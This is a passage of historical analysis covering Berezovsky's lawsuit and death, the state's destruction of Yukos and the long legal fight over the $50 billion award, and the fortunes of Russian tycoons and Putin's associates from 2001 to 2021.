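Anything Berezovsky thought Putin owed him for ORT's campaign in 1999 was likewise at best a debt of honour, and Putin did not recognise it. Abramovich accepted that he owed Berezovsky, saying that a client could not simply end a krysha relationship because he owed his protector the survival of his business. Gloster found that Abramovich's $1.3 billion was a final payment to settle this obligation, made when Berezovsky was already in exile and had no political protection left to sell. The money reached Berezovsky and Patarkatsishvili under cover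 of a sham contract in which a company called Devonia purported to buy Sibneft shares from them, so that a British bank would accept the funds.

The best argument that Berezovsky had more than a protector's claim is the size of the payment, since few people would give a powerless man so much out of honour. Gloster suspected that the three men had other business arrangements not mentioned in court. But Berezovsky had to prove his version and was almost the only witness to it. She called him "inherently unreliable", said he treated truth as "a transitory, flexible concept", and thought that he had sometimes lied deliberately and sometimes deluded himself. She found Abramovich truthful and on the whole reliable. On 31 August 2012 she dismissed both claims, which The Moscow Times put at $5 billion for Sibneft and $565 million for RusAl.

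The verdict is a further reason to doubt Berezovsky's stories about Putin's rise and the Aeroflot money behind Unity where nobody else supports them.

### Exile and death

Berezovsky applied for asylum in Britain in October 2001 and received it in September 2003. He spent much of his fortune campaigning against Putin from London, without any visible effect on Russian politics. In November 2007 a Moscow court convicted him in his absence of embezzling money from Aeroflot, a charge he denied. In a 2012 action in the High Court in London, the airline sought to enforce Russian judgments that held him and Glushkov liable for the fraud (*Joint Stock Company (Aeroflot – Russian Airlines) v Berezovsky and Another*).

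Glushkov had left prison in March 2004, when a Russian court convicted him of lesser offences and released him because of the time he had already served. He joined Berezovsky in Britain two years later. Patarkatsishvili had died in England in 2008.

On 23 March 2013, less than seven months after losing his lawsuit against Abramovich, Berezovsky was found dead at his former wife's house near Ascot, west of London. He was 67. The police thought the evidence was consistent with hanging, but a pathologist hired by his family believed that someone had strangled him. The coroner recorded an open verdict because the evidence did not establish how he died. Putin's spokesman said that Berezovsky had written to the president shortly before his death to ask for forgiveness and permission to come home.

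## The destruction of Yukos, from 2003 to the latest court rulings

Gusinsky and Berezovsky lost businesses that depended on the state. Khodorkovsky seemed to be in a much stronger position. He had obtained his oil company, Yukos, through loans for shares, but it sold oil abroad for dollars and did not need government money. By 2003 it was Russia's largest private oil producer and pumped about a fifth of the country's oil, but by the end of 2007 it no longer existed.

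### Khodorkovsky's position in 2003

In the late 1990s Yukos was notorious for mistreating minority shareholders. Khodorkovsky then began to publish accounts to international standards, pay dividends and hire foreign managers. The company's market value rose sharply in the same years.

Khodorkovsky said openly that he financed two liberal parties, Yabloko and the Union of Right Forces, and other Yukos shareholders supported the Communists. Vladimir Dubov, one of the main shareholders, sat in the Duma and headed its subcommittee on tax. Deputies friendly to the company helped defeat bills that would have raised taxes on oil. Nobody has established how many votes Yukos could count on, but its political activity clearly went beyond what the Kremlin understood the 2000 bargain to allow.

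Khodorkovsky also wanted to export oil without depending on the state. Transneft, a state company, owned the long-distance pipelines, so the government could limit any producer's exports. Yukos promoted its own pipeline from eastern Siberia to Daqing in China, and joined other oil companies in proposing a private line to the northern port of Murmansk.

In 2003 Yukos agreed to merge with Abramovich's Sibneft and acquired 92 percent of its shares. Meanwhile, Khodorkovsky was talking to ExxonMobil and ChevronTexaco about selling one of them a large stake. An American shareholder of that size would have made it much harder for the Russian state to seize the company.

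### The Kremlin meeting and "State and Oligarchy"

On 19 February 2003 Putin met leading businessmen in the Kremlin, with television cameras present for part of the discussion. Khodorkovsky gave a presentation on corruption. His main example was the state oil company Rosneft's purchase of a small oil company, Severnaya Neft, for about $600 million, a price he thought suspiciously high. Putin answered that Rosneft needed more reserves, asked how Yukos had acquired so many, and reminded Khodorkovsky that Yukos had had tax problems.

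The exchange put Khodorkovsky in conflict with both the president and the people around Rosneft. It also touched on a weakness shared by all the fortunes of the 1990s.

In May the Council for National Strategy, a group of political analysts headed by Stanislav Belkovsky, published a report called "State and Oligarchy". It claimed that the biggest owners, led by Khodorkovsky, were preparing an "oligarchic coup". They supposedly planned to buy enough influence in the next Duma to make the government answer to parliament instead of the president, perhaps with Khodorkovsky as prime minister.

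Such a plan would have been legal but very hard to carry out. Amending the constitution required the votes of two thirds of the Duma, or 300 deputies, and three quarters of the upper house, plus the approval of most regions. The Communists and the two liberal parties agreed on almost nothing else. Many observers suspected that siloviki in the Kremlin had encouraged the report, though nobody has proved it. The report mattered because it described party funding, until then a common practice among tycoons, as an attempt to take power.

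### The arrests

Officers arrested Alexei Pichugin, a manager in Yukos's security department, in June 2003. On 2 July they arrested Platon Lebedev, Khodorkovsky's closest business partner, over the 1994 privatisation of a fertiliser producer, Apatit. Khodorkovsky could have left Russia, as Gusinsky and Berezovsky had done, but he said he would rather be a political prisoner than an exile, and went on a speaking tour of the regions. On 25 October armed officers boarded his plane at an airport in Siberia and took him to Moscow.

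Two days later, six weeks before the Duma election, Putin told businessmen and officials to stop their "hysteria" and ruled out any bargaining over the case. Voloshin, his chief of staff and the most senior member of the Family still in office, resigned within the week.

Abramovich's group moved away from Khodorkovsky almost at once. In November the two companies announced that they were calling off the merger at the request of Sibneft's former owners, who then sued to get their shares back. They had a good commercial reason to leave a partner whose chief executive was in prison, but the lawsuit also deprived Yukos of an asset it would soon need to pay its taxes.

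### The tax claims

The tax claims rested on a real scheme. The European Court of Human Rights, in *OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2011), set out how the Russian authorities thought it had worked:

1. Yukos set up or controlled trading companies in regions with very low taxes, such as Mordovia and Kalmykia. For the year 2000 the ministry counted 22 of them. Most had no staff or assets, and strangers owned them on paper.
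2. The trading companies bought oil from Yukos's own production units at reduced prices and resold it at home or abroad, so most of the profit arose where the tax was low.
3. They then transferred the money, as a gift, to a fund that Yukos owned.

The company denied that it controlled most of these traders. But their nominal owners testified that they had signed whatever Yukos put in front of them. Yukos's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had also warned its managers in a confidential report that the gifts to the fund broke Russian law. (In 2007 the auditor withdrew its approval of ten years of Yukos accounts. It was under investigation in Russia itself by then, so the earlier warning is the better evidence.)

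The timing is harder to explain as ordinary tax collection. The local tax office had already inspected Yukos's taxes for 2000 between November 2002 and March 2003. It found fairly minor errors, and the company accepted its decision that July. On 8 December 2003, six weeks after Khodorkovsky's arrest, the Tax Ministry began a second inspection of the same year. It finished in three weeks and claimed about 99 billion roubles, or $3.4 billion. Three more years followed:

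| Tax year | Date of demand | Unpaid tax (bn roubles) | Interest | Penalties | Total | Time to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 14 April 2004 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.2 | 99.4 | 1 day after delivery |
| 2001 | 2 September 2004 | 50.8 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 119.9 | 2 days |
| 2002 | 16 November 2004 | 90.3 | 31.5 | 72.0 | 193.8 | 1 day |
| 2003 | 6 December 2004 | 86.2 | 15.2 | 68.9 | 170.4 | 1 day |
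| All four | | 275.3 | 107.4 | 200.8 | 583.5 | |

The courts later made small reductions to the tax demands. At the exchange rate of December 2004, the four demands came to about $21 billion, of which 53 percent was interest and penalties. The penalty was 40 percent of the unpaid tax for 2000 and rose to 80 percent for the later years because Yukos then counted as a repeat offender. With the assessment for 2004, the total passed $24 billion, according to the High Court of England and Wales in *Hulley v Russia* (2026).

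### How the state kept Yukos from paying

On 14 April 2004, the ministry issued its first demand and, before payment was due, asked a Moscow court to freeze Yukos's property. The court did so the next day. Yukos could still produce and sell oil, but it could not sell its shares in other companies to raise cash. On 18 May, the ministry filed more than 42,000 pages of evidence, by the government's own count. Yukos's lawyers had a few days to study it before the hearings began on 21 May.

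In mid-June Putin said publicly that the state had no interest in bankrupting Yukos. On 30 June bailiffs gave the company five days to pay its whole tax bill for 2000 and froze the money in its Russian bank accounts.

The ban on selling assets and the speed of the new demands were bigger obstacles to Yukos paying its debt than the frozen bank accounts were. Many histories treat the freeze as the main reason it could not pay, but the record is less clear. The freezing orders covered only the cash in the accounts on 30 June, and Yukos later paid part of its debt through the same accounts. By 21 October the bailiffs had collected 79.6 billion roubles, about four fifths of the original bill for 2000. New demands then raised what Yukos owed from $7.1 billion on 18 November to $12.4 billion on 17 December, even though it had been paying since July.

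Yukos also owed the bailiffs an enforcement fee of 7 percent of the whole debt. The fee came to more than 43 billion roubles, or about €1.2 billion, far more than the bailiffs could have spent on enforcement. Yukos had to pay it before it could start paying the debt itself.

Yukos offered three times to pay its tax debt with shares in Sibneft, which it valued at more than $4 billion. The bailiffs reasonably refused them because Sibneft's former owners claimed most of the shares. Yukos then offered an undisputed 20 percent of Sibneft along with stakes in 15 other companies, and the ministry rejected that too. When the company asked to pay in instalments, a court refused. Russian law did not allow instalments while other tax cases against the same debtor were pending, and the ministry kept opening new ones.

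### The auction of Yuganskneftegaz

The production company Yuganskneftegaz pumped more than half of Yukos's oil. Bailiffs seized its shares on 14 July 2004, and six days later the Justice Ministry announced that it would sell the company. The state chose to sell this asset first, although all of Yukos's other Russian property was already frozen and available.

Gazprom's oil subsidiary was the favourite to buy it, with loans from a group of Western banks. On 14 December Yukos filed for bankruptcy in Houston, Texas, and two days later an American judge temporarily barred the Gazprom subsidiary and six banks from taking part in the sale. Her order had no force in Russia, but banks with business in America could hardly ignore it.

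On Sunday 19 December an unknown company called Baikal Finance Group won the auction with a bid of 260.8 billion roubles, or $9.37 billion. The company was 13 days old, had a share capital of 10,000 roubles (about $360), and listed its address as a building in the provincial city of Tver that also housed a bar and a mobile-phone shop. It was unclear how it had raised the $1.7 billion deposit. Rosneft bought the company within days. Rosneft's chairman by then was Igor Sechin, a deputy head of Putin's administration who had worked for him since St Petersburg.

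The size of the discount depends on how one treats the tax debts of Yuganskneftegaz itself. The bailiffs' own valuer, the investment bank Dresdner Kleinwort Wasserstein, put the whole company at $15.7–18.3 billion before those debts. The auction was for 76.79 percent of the shares, which carried all the votes:

0.7679 × ($15.7 to $18.3 billion) = $12.1 to $14.1 billion

By this measure the buyer paid 22 to 33 percent too little. But the government said that Yuganskneftegaz owed another 102 billion roubles in taxes, or about $3.7 billion. Subtracting that first gives:

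0.7679 × ($12.0 to $14.6 billion) = $9.2 to $11.2 billion

The price then looks low but possible. The state could therefore lower the company's price with a tax bill and then sell the company to a state-owned buyer. The Moscow Times, in *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026), puts the discount at more than 60 percent, but none of the valuations the European Court quoted supports a figure that high.

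Without Yuganskneftegaz, Yukos could not recover. Western banks that had lent it $1 billion started bankruptcy proceedings, and Rosneft took over their claim. A Russian court declared Yukos bankrupt on 4 August 2006. Rosneft and Gazprom acquired nearly all of its remaining assets. The authorities struck the company off the register on 21 November 2007.

### Two trials and a pardon

In May 2005 a Moscow court convicted Khodorkovsky and Lebedev of fraud and tax evasion and sentenced each to nine years in prison. That September an appeal court decided the case in a day and cut the sentences to eight years. The final conviction stopped Khodorkovsky from standing in a by-election to the Duma.

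Under Russian law Mikhail Khodorkovsky could have applied for early release in the autumn of 2007. In February of that year prosecutors brought new charges of embezzlement and money laundering, accusing him and Platon Lebedev of stealing practically all the oil that Yukos had produced over several years. This was hard to reconcile with the first verdict, in which the court had punished them for not paying enough tax on the sale of the same oil. In December 2010, while the judge was preparing his verdict, Putin said on television that a thief should be in jail. The judge convicted both men. After several reductions, their combined sentences would have ended in 2014.

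In December 2013, shortly before the Winter Olympics in Sochi, Putin pardoned Khodorkovsky, who had spent just over ten years in custody. Khodorkovsky had asked for the pardon without admitting guilt, and flew to Germany on the day of his release. He said he would not try to recover Yukos or seek power.

Khodorkovsky soon returned to politics from abroad, and in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, he founded the Antiwar Committee of Russia. In October 2025 the FSB accused him and other members of planning to seize power by force. The Russian broadcaster RTVI reports in *ВС признал террористическим и запретил «Антивоенный комитет России»* that they also face charges of creating or joining a terrorist group. The FSB claims they finance Ukrainian nationalist units and recruit for them.

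The public evidence for a coup is weak. The Insider's *Russia's Supreme Court designates the Russian Antiwar Committee a “terrorist movement”* reports that the FSB cited a declaration the committee adopted in Berlin in 2023, which called the Russian authorities illegitimate, and a plan for an opposition forum at the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. Neither is a plan to use force. The accused include Sergei Guriev, Rachinsky's co-author on the study of the oligarchs, who left Russia in 2013 after investigators questioned him about an expert report that criticised Khodorkovsky's second conviction. In 2026 the Supreme Court banned the committee as a terrorist movement.

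### What the European Court and the arbitrators decided

In September 2011 the European Court ruled on the complaint that Yukos had filed before its liquidation. Its findings were mixed:

- By six votes to one, the judges found that Yukos had not had enough time to prepare its defence in the case about 2000.
- By four votes to three, they found the penalties for 2000 and 2001 unlawful. The ministry had missed a three-year time limit for 2000, and Russia's Constitutional Court had rescued the claim by reinterpreting the limit afterwards. The doubled penalty for 2001 depended on the one for 2000.
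- By five votes to two, they found the enforcement disproportionate. The bailiffs had moved too fast, charged the full 7 percent fee and sold the company's "only hope of survival" without seriously considering other options.
- Unanimously, they accepted the rest of the tax assessments and found no discrimination against Yukos.
- Unanimously, they found no violation of Article 18, the rule against hidden purposes.

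The judges' finding that a political motive was unproven has been very useful to the Russian government, but it is weaker than a finding that the state had acted in good faith. The judges began from the assumption that the tax debt was legitimate and required "incontrovertible and direct proof" of a hidden purpose. Yukos had nothing like the signed annex that had won Gusinsky his case. In 2020 the court ruled that Khodorkovsky's second trial had been unfair, but it again declined to find a political purpose.

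The two judges who dissented on enforcement made the best case for the Russian state. They argued that Yukos had evaded taxes on an unprecedented scale, ignored its auditor and obstructed inspectors, so it could not complain if the state collected the money quickly and harshly. This argument would justify large penalties, but it is a less convincing reason for selling the main production company first, since a working Yukos could have kept paying.

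An arbitration tribunal in The Hague reached a much harsher conclusion. Three holding companies that together owned 61 percent of Yukos had sued Russia under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy and which Russia had signed but never ratified. On 18 July 2014 the three arbitrators unanimously held that Russia's measures had the same effect as expropriation (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Final Awards Issued in 3 Arbitrations Between Former Shareholders of Yukos*, 2014). They called the auction rigged and the sale of Yuganskneftegaz "a devious and calculated expropriation" (quoted in Mondaq, *historic award in the yukos majority shareholders arbitration*). They also doubted that the state had mainly wanted to collect taxes, because it had never engaged with the company's settlement offers.

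The arbitrators agreed that Yukos had committed some tax fraud, so they cut the damages by a quarter, from about $66.7 billion to $50.0 billion.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to because they addressed different questions. The arbitrators had to decide whether the measures together amounted to taking the company, and they could infer the state's intentions from the whole course of events. They also heard Andrei Illarionov, Putin's economic adviser during the affair, who testified that the authorities had formed a special unit in February 2003 to fabricate evidence against Yukos. Russia later accused the shareholders of secretly paying him. A Dutch appeal court ruled that Russia had raised its allegations of fraud in the arbitration too late and that they would have failed anyway.

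The European Court awarded the shareholders separate compensation in 2014, amounting to €1.866 billion according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Strasbourg's €1.8bn award against Russia* (2014). Russia has not paid it. In 2017 its Constitutional Court ruled that payment would violate the constitution.

### Collecting the $50 billion

Russia tried for eleven years to have the arbitration award annulled in the Netherlands. A court in The Hague annulled it in 2016, an appeal court restored it in 2020, and on 17 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal. The award is now final, but the shareholders still have to find Russian state property abroad and persuade each country's courts to let them take it. With interest, Russia owes them more than $65 billion.

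The shareholders won their most important recent victory in London on 2 March 2026, when the High Court rejected Russia's remaining objections, including the claim that Khodorkovsky and his partners had acquired Yukos through bribery. Mr Justice Bright did not decide whether they had, but held that such allegations could not block the award and that "sinners" could rely on the law as much as saints (Mondaq, *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga*). Russia avoided only the shareholders' legal costs, about $50 million plus interest. It has appealed, and on 22 October 2026 the Court of Appeal ordered it to deposit nearly £1 million as security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Simson, 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*).

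In the United States, the case over the $50 billion Yukos award is on hold. An appeal court had sent it back to the trial judge to decide again whether Russia could be sued there, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Russia's petition (RBC, *Суд США отклонил жалобу России по делу ЮКОСа на $50 млрд*). In October the trial court asked why it should not wait for a ruling in a parallel case on the same question (Simson 2026, *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*). On 9 November, Dreid (2026) reported in *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit* that the judge had decided to wait.

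The shareholders have so far collected about $1.9 million, mostly from the sale of Russian vodka trademarks. That is about three cents for every $1,000 they are owed. Khodorkovsky says he would receive nothing in any case, because he gave up his stake while in prison. His partner Leonid Nevzlin, who had moved to Israel, took it over.

### Why did the state destroy Yukos?

Writers usually give four explanations for the destruction of Yukos: the company evaded taxes, Khodorkovsky threatened Putin politically, Sechin's circle wanted the company, or the Kremlin wanted control of oil. Each explains part of what happened.

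The state was able to win in court because Yukos had evaded taxes, but that does not explain why inspectors found only minor errors before the arrests and $3.4 billion in unpaid tax afterwards. Other oil companies had also moved profits to low-tax regions, and they kept their businesses. The European Court rejected the complaint of discrimination but did not explain why the ministry started with Yukos.

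The political threat Khodorkovsky posed fits the timing of his arrest, just before an election in which he was funding several parties. It is also the best explanation for the second trial. By February 2007 Yukos was bankrupt and the state already had its main production company. Keeping Khodorkovsky in prison gained officials little more property, but it kept him out of the presidential elections of 2008 and 2012.

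Khodorkovsky has blamed Sechin for the attack on Yukos. Sechin's company, Rosneft, benefited the most, and Khodorkovsky had publicly accused it of a corrupt purchase. But if Sechin had planned the attack for Rosneft, it is odd that Gazprom was expected to buy Yuganskneftegaz until three days before the auction. More likely, officials agreed to break up Yukos before deciding who would get it, and the American judge's order helped Rosneft.

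The Kremlin did want more control over oil, which the private pipelines and the talks with the American companies would have reduced. But the state could also buy what it wanted, as it did in 2005, when Gazprom paid about $13 billion for Abramovich's Sibneft after its ties to Yukos had been cut. Abramovich stayed free and kept his money, while Khodorkovsky lost his company and went to prison, and the main difference between them was their relationship with Putin.

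On this evidence, Khodorkovsky's politics probably led to his arrest. Once he was in prison and nobody powerful would defend him, officials could seize a very large company, and the tax claims gave them a legal way to do it. This order of events also fits Putin's assurance of June 2004. He may have been lying, or he may have meant it and changed his mind when the company became available, but either way Yukos could not hold him to it.

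### The effect on other owners

The other owners learned that a legal tax scheme could become a crime after the fact, so they had a strong reason to pay more. Sibneft and the oil company TNK-BP, in which Fridman's group was a shareholder, both received back-tax claims of about $1 billion and survived. The extra tax that companies paid out of fear is hard to measure, because payments would have increased even without the Yukos case. Oil prices were rising, and from 2004 federal law left the regions less room to offer tax breaks.

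Putin seems to have recognised that owners were frightened. In March 2005 he proposed cutting the time limit for challenging privatisation deals from ten years to three, and parliament agreed that summer. The new limit protected owners from lawsuits over the privatisations of the 1990s, but not from tax claims, which had been enough to destroy Yukos.

The effect on political funding was clearer. In the Duma election of 7 December 2003, Yabloko won 4.3 percent and the Union of Right Forces 4.0 percent, both below the 5 percent threshold for party-list seats that they had passed in 1999. They had lost their best-known donor six weeks earlier, though hostile television and their own quarrels also hurt them. United Russia, the successor to Unity, soon controlled two thirds of the chamber, so tycoons had much less reason to court individual deputies. After 2003 no owner of comparable wealth living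 in Russia financed several parties against the Kremlin's wishes.

Investment suffered only briefly. The net outflow of private capital rose from about $2 billion in 2003 to about $9 billion in 2004. Growth in oil output fell from 11 percent in 2003 to between 2 and 3 percent in 2005, probably partly because Yukos, the fastest-growing producer, was broken up. But capital was flowing into Russia again by 2006. That July Rosneft, whose most valuable asset was Yuganskneftegaz, which the state had taken from Yukos, sold more than $10 billion of its shares in London and Moscow, and BP was among the buyers. Foreign investors were willing to own part of the seized assets as long as the state was on their side.

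## Tycoons who kept their property and Putin's newly rich friends, 2001–2021

Most of the men who had grown rich under Yeltsin avoided exile and prison and stayed in business after the Yukos affair. Many became far richer than they had been when they influenced the government. In return they did what Putin wanted, often without an explicit order. From the mid-2000s they shared the economy with a newer group, made up of Putin's old friends and of former security officers who ran state companies.

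### Aven's quarterly meetings

Pyotr Aven, the head of Alfa Bank and one of the seven bankers of 1996, described how this worked to Robert Mueller, the American special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election and reported in 2019. Aven said he was one of about 50 wealthy businessmen who regularly met Putin in the Kremlin, and that he also met Putin alone once a quarter. He said he took any suggestion or criticism from Putin as an implicit directive and expected consequences if he ignored it.

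Late in 2016 Putin told Aven that the United States might impose sanctions on him or his bank, and suggested that he protect himself. Putin also complained that he did not know whom to talk to around Donald Trump, who had just won the election. Putin never told Aven to contact Trump's team, but Aven concluded that Putin expected him to try. Aven asked Richard Burt, a former American ambassador who sat on the board of one of his companies, to help him reach the team. The attempt failed. Putin asked about it at their next meeting and at several later ones.

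Aven's account fits what other tycoons did in these years, although he had a reason to tell American investigators that he could not have refused. It also shows why the tycoons' obedience left so little evidence. Gusinsky could take a signed annex to a court in Strasbourg, but Aven had only a conversation in which Putin had ordered nothing. Without an explicit order, a businessman also had to guess how much effort would be enough.

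The American Interest, a Washington magazine, wrote in 2016 that Mikhail Fridman and almost all of Alfa's other top managers had moved to London. Aven's friends said privately that he stayed in Moscow "as a hostage". This is gossip, but it would explain why he kept going to the meetings.

### Abramovich in Chukotka

Roman Abramovich did his service in Chukotka, an Arctic region opposite Alaska with fewer than 60,000 people. Its voters elected him governor in December 2000, and he and his companies spent an estimated $1 billion or more on housing, schools and hospitals there. He also benefited somewhat from the post, because Sibneft's trading firms registered in Chukotka and paid reduced taxes, much as Yukos's did in Mordovia.

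By most accounts, Abramovich wanted to leave after one term as governor. By then Putin had abolished direct elections for governors, and he reappointed Abramovich in October 2005. Abramovich left office only in July 2008, after Dmitry Medvedev had succeeded Putin as president and Putin had become prime minister.

The reappointment came a few weeks after Gazprom agreed to pay about $13 billion for roughly 73 percent of Sibneft. In the loans-for-shares scheme the state had received $107.3 million for 51 percent. These prices value the whole company at:

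- 1995–97: $107.3 million ÷ 0.51 = about $210 million
- 2005: $13 billion ÷ 0.73 = about $17.8 billion

The state therefore bought Sibneft back for about 85 times what it had sold it for. An ordinary purchase would have cost far more than the original sale price in any case, because oil had become much more expensive and Sibneft pumped more of it. But the Yukos case had made clear that the state did not have to buy on ordinary terms.

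### Deripaska's pen

Oleg Deripaska, who controlled most of Russia's aluminium industry, told the Financial Times in 2007 that he would give up his company if the state asked for it and did not separate himself from the state. In 2008 he borrowed from Western banks to buy a quarter of Norilsk Nickel, just before the financial crisis halved the value of most Russian companies. The state bank VEB lent his company $4.5 billion that autumn so that the foreign lenders would not take the shares.

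In June 2009 residents of Pikalyovo, a town east of St Petersburg, blocked a main road because three linked factories had stopped work and owed them wages. Deripaska owned one of the factories. Putin flew in, compared the owners to cockroaches in front of television cameras, and warned that the state would restart the plants without them if they could not agree. He threw down a contract and a pen, called Deripaska over to sign, then told him to give the pen back.

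The unpaid wages came to about 41 million roubles, or $1.3 million, a tiny fraction of the VEB loan. Putin could have settled the dispute with a telephone call. Instead he went in person and blamed the factory owners for the effects of the crisis, while his government was lending them billions. Deripaska kept the factory and the rest of his business.

### Potanin's ski resort

Vladimir Potanin built the Rosa Khutor ski resort for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, which cost more than $2 billion. VEB lent much of the money and later eased the terms, so it is hard to say how much Potanin paid himself. Deripaska rebuilt the city's airport and built an Olympic village, also partly with loans from VEB.

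Potanin suffered a clearer loss after a Norilsk Nickel fuel tank collapsed in 2020 and spilled about 20,000 tons of diesel in the Arctic. Putin reprimanded him on a televised video call. A court ordered the company to pay 146 billion roubles, about $2 billion, the largest environmental penalty in Russian history, and the company paid without appealing. The spill was serious, and a government anywhere might have imposed a heavy fine. Still, the penalty was nearly nine times the $230.2 million that the state had received for 38 percent of the company in the 1990s, before adjusting for inflation.

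### Prokhorov's permitted opposition

Mikhail Prokhorov, Potanin's former partner, was the only tycoon of his rank who stayed in Russia and stood against Putin. In 2011 he became leader of Right Cause, a small liberal party. *The Atlas That has Not Shrugged* (Markus 2017), an essay on why the oligarchs did not press for change, reports that Medvedev wanted a liberal party of his own to balance Putin's influence and gave the task to Vladislav Surkov, the Kremlin official who managed party politics. Putin's side signalled to well-known liberal officials to stay away from Right Cause. Surkov then made deals with other party leaders and pushed Prokhorov out, and Medvedev did not intervene. Prokhorov vowed to fight Surkov, then left for a month's holiday in Turkey.

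In December 2011 Prokhorov announced that he would run for president. The election commission accepted the two million signatures he needed but rejected those of Grigory Yavlinsky, a more experienced critic of Putin. Prokhorov came third in March 2012 with 8 percent. Markus calls him and the banker Alexander Lebedev "Trojans", businessmen who took part in official politics, favoured democracy and avoided criticising Putin directly. Markus takes the 8 percent as a sign that such men were better connected to Russian voters than the exiles were. That is plausible, but many of these voters may have chosen Prokhorov because he was the only liberal candidate the commission had allowed to run.

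Prokhorov founded another party, Civic Platform, and left it in 2015. His news company, RBC, was meanwhile reporting on the business affairs of Putin's relatives and friends. In April 2016 officers searched the offices of his holding company, and a month later RBC's three top editors left. He sold RBC in 2017. The authorities denied that these events were connected, and nobody has produced an order. The sequence resembles what happened to Gusinsky in 2000, except that Prokhorov gave in much sooner and kept most of his fortune.

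### Putin's friends and the silovarchs

Markus divides the very rich of the 2010s into three groups. Putin's friends knew him personally, through his career, his hobbies or the Ozero cooperative, a group of neighbours who owned country houses near St Petersburg. The silovarchs owed their wealth to contacts in the security services or the army. Everyone else, including Potanin, Deripaska and most of the other surviving tycoons of the 1990s, was an outsider. The groups overlapped, and outsiders also depended on the state.

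Gennady Timchenko, a friend of Putin's from St Petersburg, co-owned the oil trader Gunvor, which sold a large part of Russia's oil exports. According to The American Interest, he first appeared on the Forbes list in 2008, in 43rd place, and was sixth in 2014, with about $15 billion. Arkady Rotenberg practised judo with Putin as a boy. In 2008 he bought several construction companies from Gazprom, then earned billions building pipelines for it. He entered the Forbes list in 2010, in 99th place, and was 27th in 2014, with $4 billion.

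In 2011 a company controlled by Yury Kovalchuk, a friend of Putin and the main shareholder of Bank Rossiya, bought 25 percent of Channel One, the former ORT, from Abramovich. Berezovsky had sold these shares under pressure ten years earlier.

The best-known silovarch is Igor Sechin, who became chief executive of Rosneft in 2012. He controlled the company's money without owning the company, and he could call on officials. Treisman introduced the term in *Putin's Silovarchs*, an article from Putin's second term. He argued that silovarchs could use intelligence networks, prosecutors and armed force against business rivals, whereas an ordinary tycoon had to hire or bribe someone else to do so. He thought the West's best hope for Russian democracy was to draw leading siloviki into international business. This did not work with Rosneft, which remained as close to the Kremlin as before after BP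 came to own almost a fifth of it in 2013.

Sonin and Lamberova, in *Economic Transition and the Rise of Alternative Institutions*, suggest that a ruler may prefer old friends to more capable managers because capable subordinates are more likely to change sides. A challenger would want them too, while a friend with few talents has little chance of a post under anyone else. In their model, a leader whom no institutions constrain fills important posts with such friends and has no interest in building courts or rules, under which competence would matter more.

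They then used data on the richest Russians to test whether ties to Putin went with greater wealth. Men with a direct connection to his personal circle were significantly richer. The advantage was larger in years of high oil prices, when there was more to hand out, and smaller for men who were already prominent in the network of business connections. This is what one would expect if Putin's friends were living on the state's oil income. However, the data include only people who became rich, so they can't be used to tell how many of Putin's friends did not.

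Some fortunes may belong to someone other than their registered owner. *Putin and the Proxies*, an investigation by OCCRP, a network of journalists who cover corruption, estimated the wealth of Putin's family and inner circle at nearly $24 billion in 2017. Three of the people on its list, including the cellist Sergei Roldugin, held enormous assets but seemed to know little about their companies.

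Friendship with Putin did not permanently protect a tycoon's property either. The American Interest claims that Putin's friends were the only people in Russia who truly owned their property, but Markus points out that the circle of friends changed. Sergei Pugachyov, who says he helped to make Putin president, belonged to it in the early 2000s and was nicknamed "the Kremlin's banker". By 2010 Putin had moved closer to older friends such as Rotenberg. By 2012 Pugachyov was in exile and facing criminal charges. He claims that the state took assets he values at about $15 billion.

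### How much the tycoons owned

The outsiders still held the larger share of the wealth. In 2003 researchers working with Guriev and Rachinsky traced the owners of about 1,700 large firms in 45 sectors. They interviewed bankers, consultants and business advisers, and when one firm owned another, they followed the chain of ownership up to a person, a government or a foreign company. They credited a group that owned 60 percent of a firm with 60 percent of its workers and sales.

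| Owner | Share of employment | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 22 oligarch groups | 42% | 39% |
| Other private Russian owners | 22% | 13% |
| Federal government | 15% | 26% |
| Regional governments | 6% | 6% |
| Foreign owners | 3% | 8% |
| No data | 12% | 8% |

These are shares of a sample of big companies, so they overstate the oligarchs' place in the whole economy. For 32 industrial sectors, however, Guriev and Rachinsky also compared the oligarchs' sales with those of the entire sector. The groups had 72 percent of sales in oil, 80 percent in aluminium and only 1 percent in natural gas, where Gazprom dominated. Over all 32 sectors they had 39 percent. The output of these sectors equalled half of GDP in 2001, so the oligarchs' sales came to about:

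0.39 × 50 percent ≈ 20 percent of GDP

Treisman's generous estimate for the seven bankers' industrial companies in 1996 was 6 percent, also based on sales. The 22 groups include men who were never among the seven, such as the managers of Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz, so the two figures do not show how much the same fortunes grew. But private tycoons as a class clearly had much greater economic weight under Putin in 2003 than the bankers had when they boasted of running the country.

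Braguinsky objects that the study is mostly a snapshot of a few groups. It also dates from just before the state moved back into oil. Even after that, owners who sold on good terms did very well. In 2013 Rosneft bought the oil company TNK-BP and paid Fridman, Viktor Vekselberg, Len Blavatnik and their partners about $28 billion for their half. In 2004 Guriev and Rachinsky had valued everything these groups owned at $14.6 billion.

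### Who stayed a billionaire

In *Russia's Billionaires*, Treisman (2016) followed the Forbes lists from 1996 to 2015. Of the 17 Russians on the list in 2003, 11 were still there in 2015. Among people who had become billionaires before 2008, Russians were more likely than Americans to remain billionaires.

Treisman found that the state had used threats or prosecutions to expropriate all nine Russians who stopped being billionaires between 2000 and 2005. Six were shareholders in Yukos and three in Gazprom. Another 63 dropped out between 2006 and 2015, but he found significant state pressure in only two cases. Investigators repeatedly raided Lebedev's bank, and a state bank took over Andrei Borodin's, arguably to protect its depositors. Most of the rest lost their money to rivals, the financial crisis of 2008, or the fall of the oil price and the rouble in 2014.

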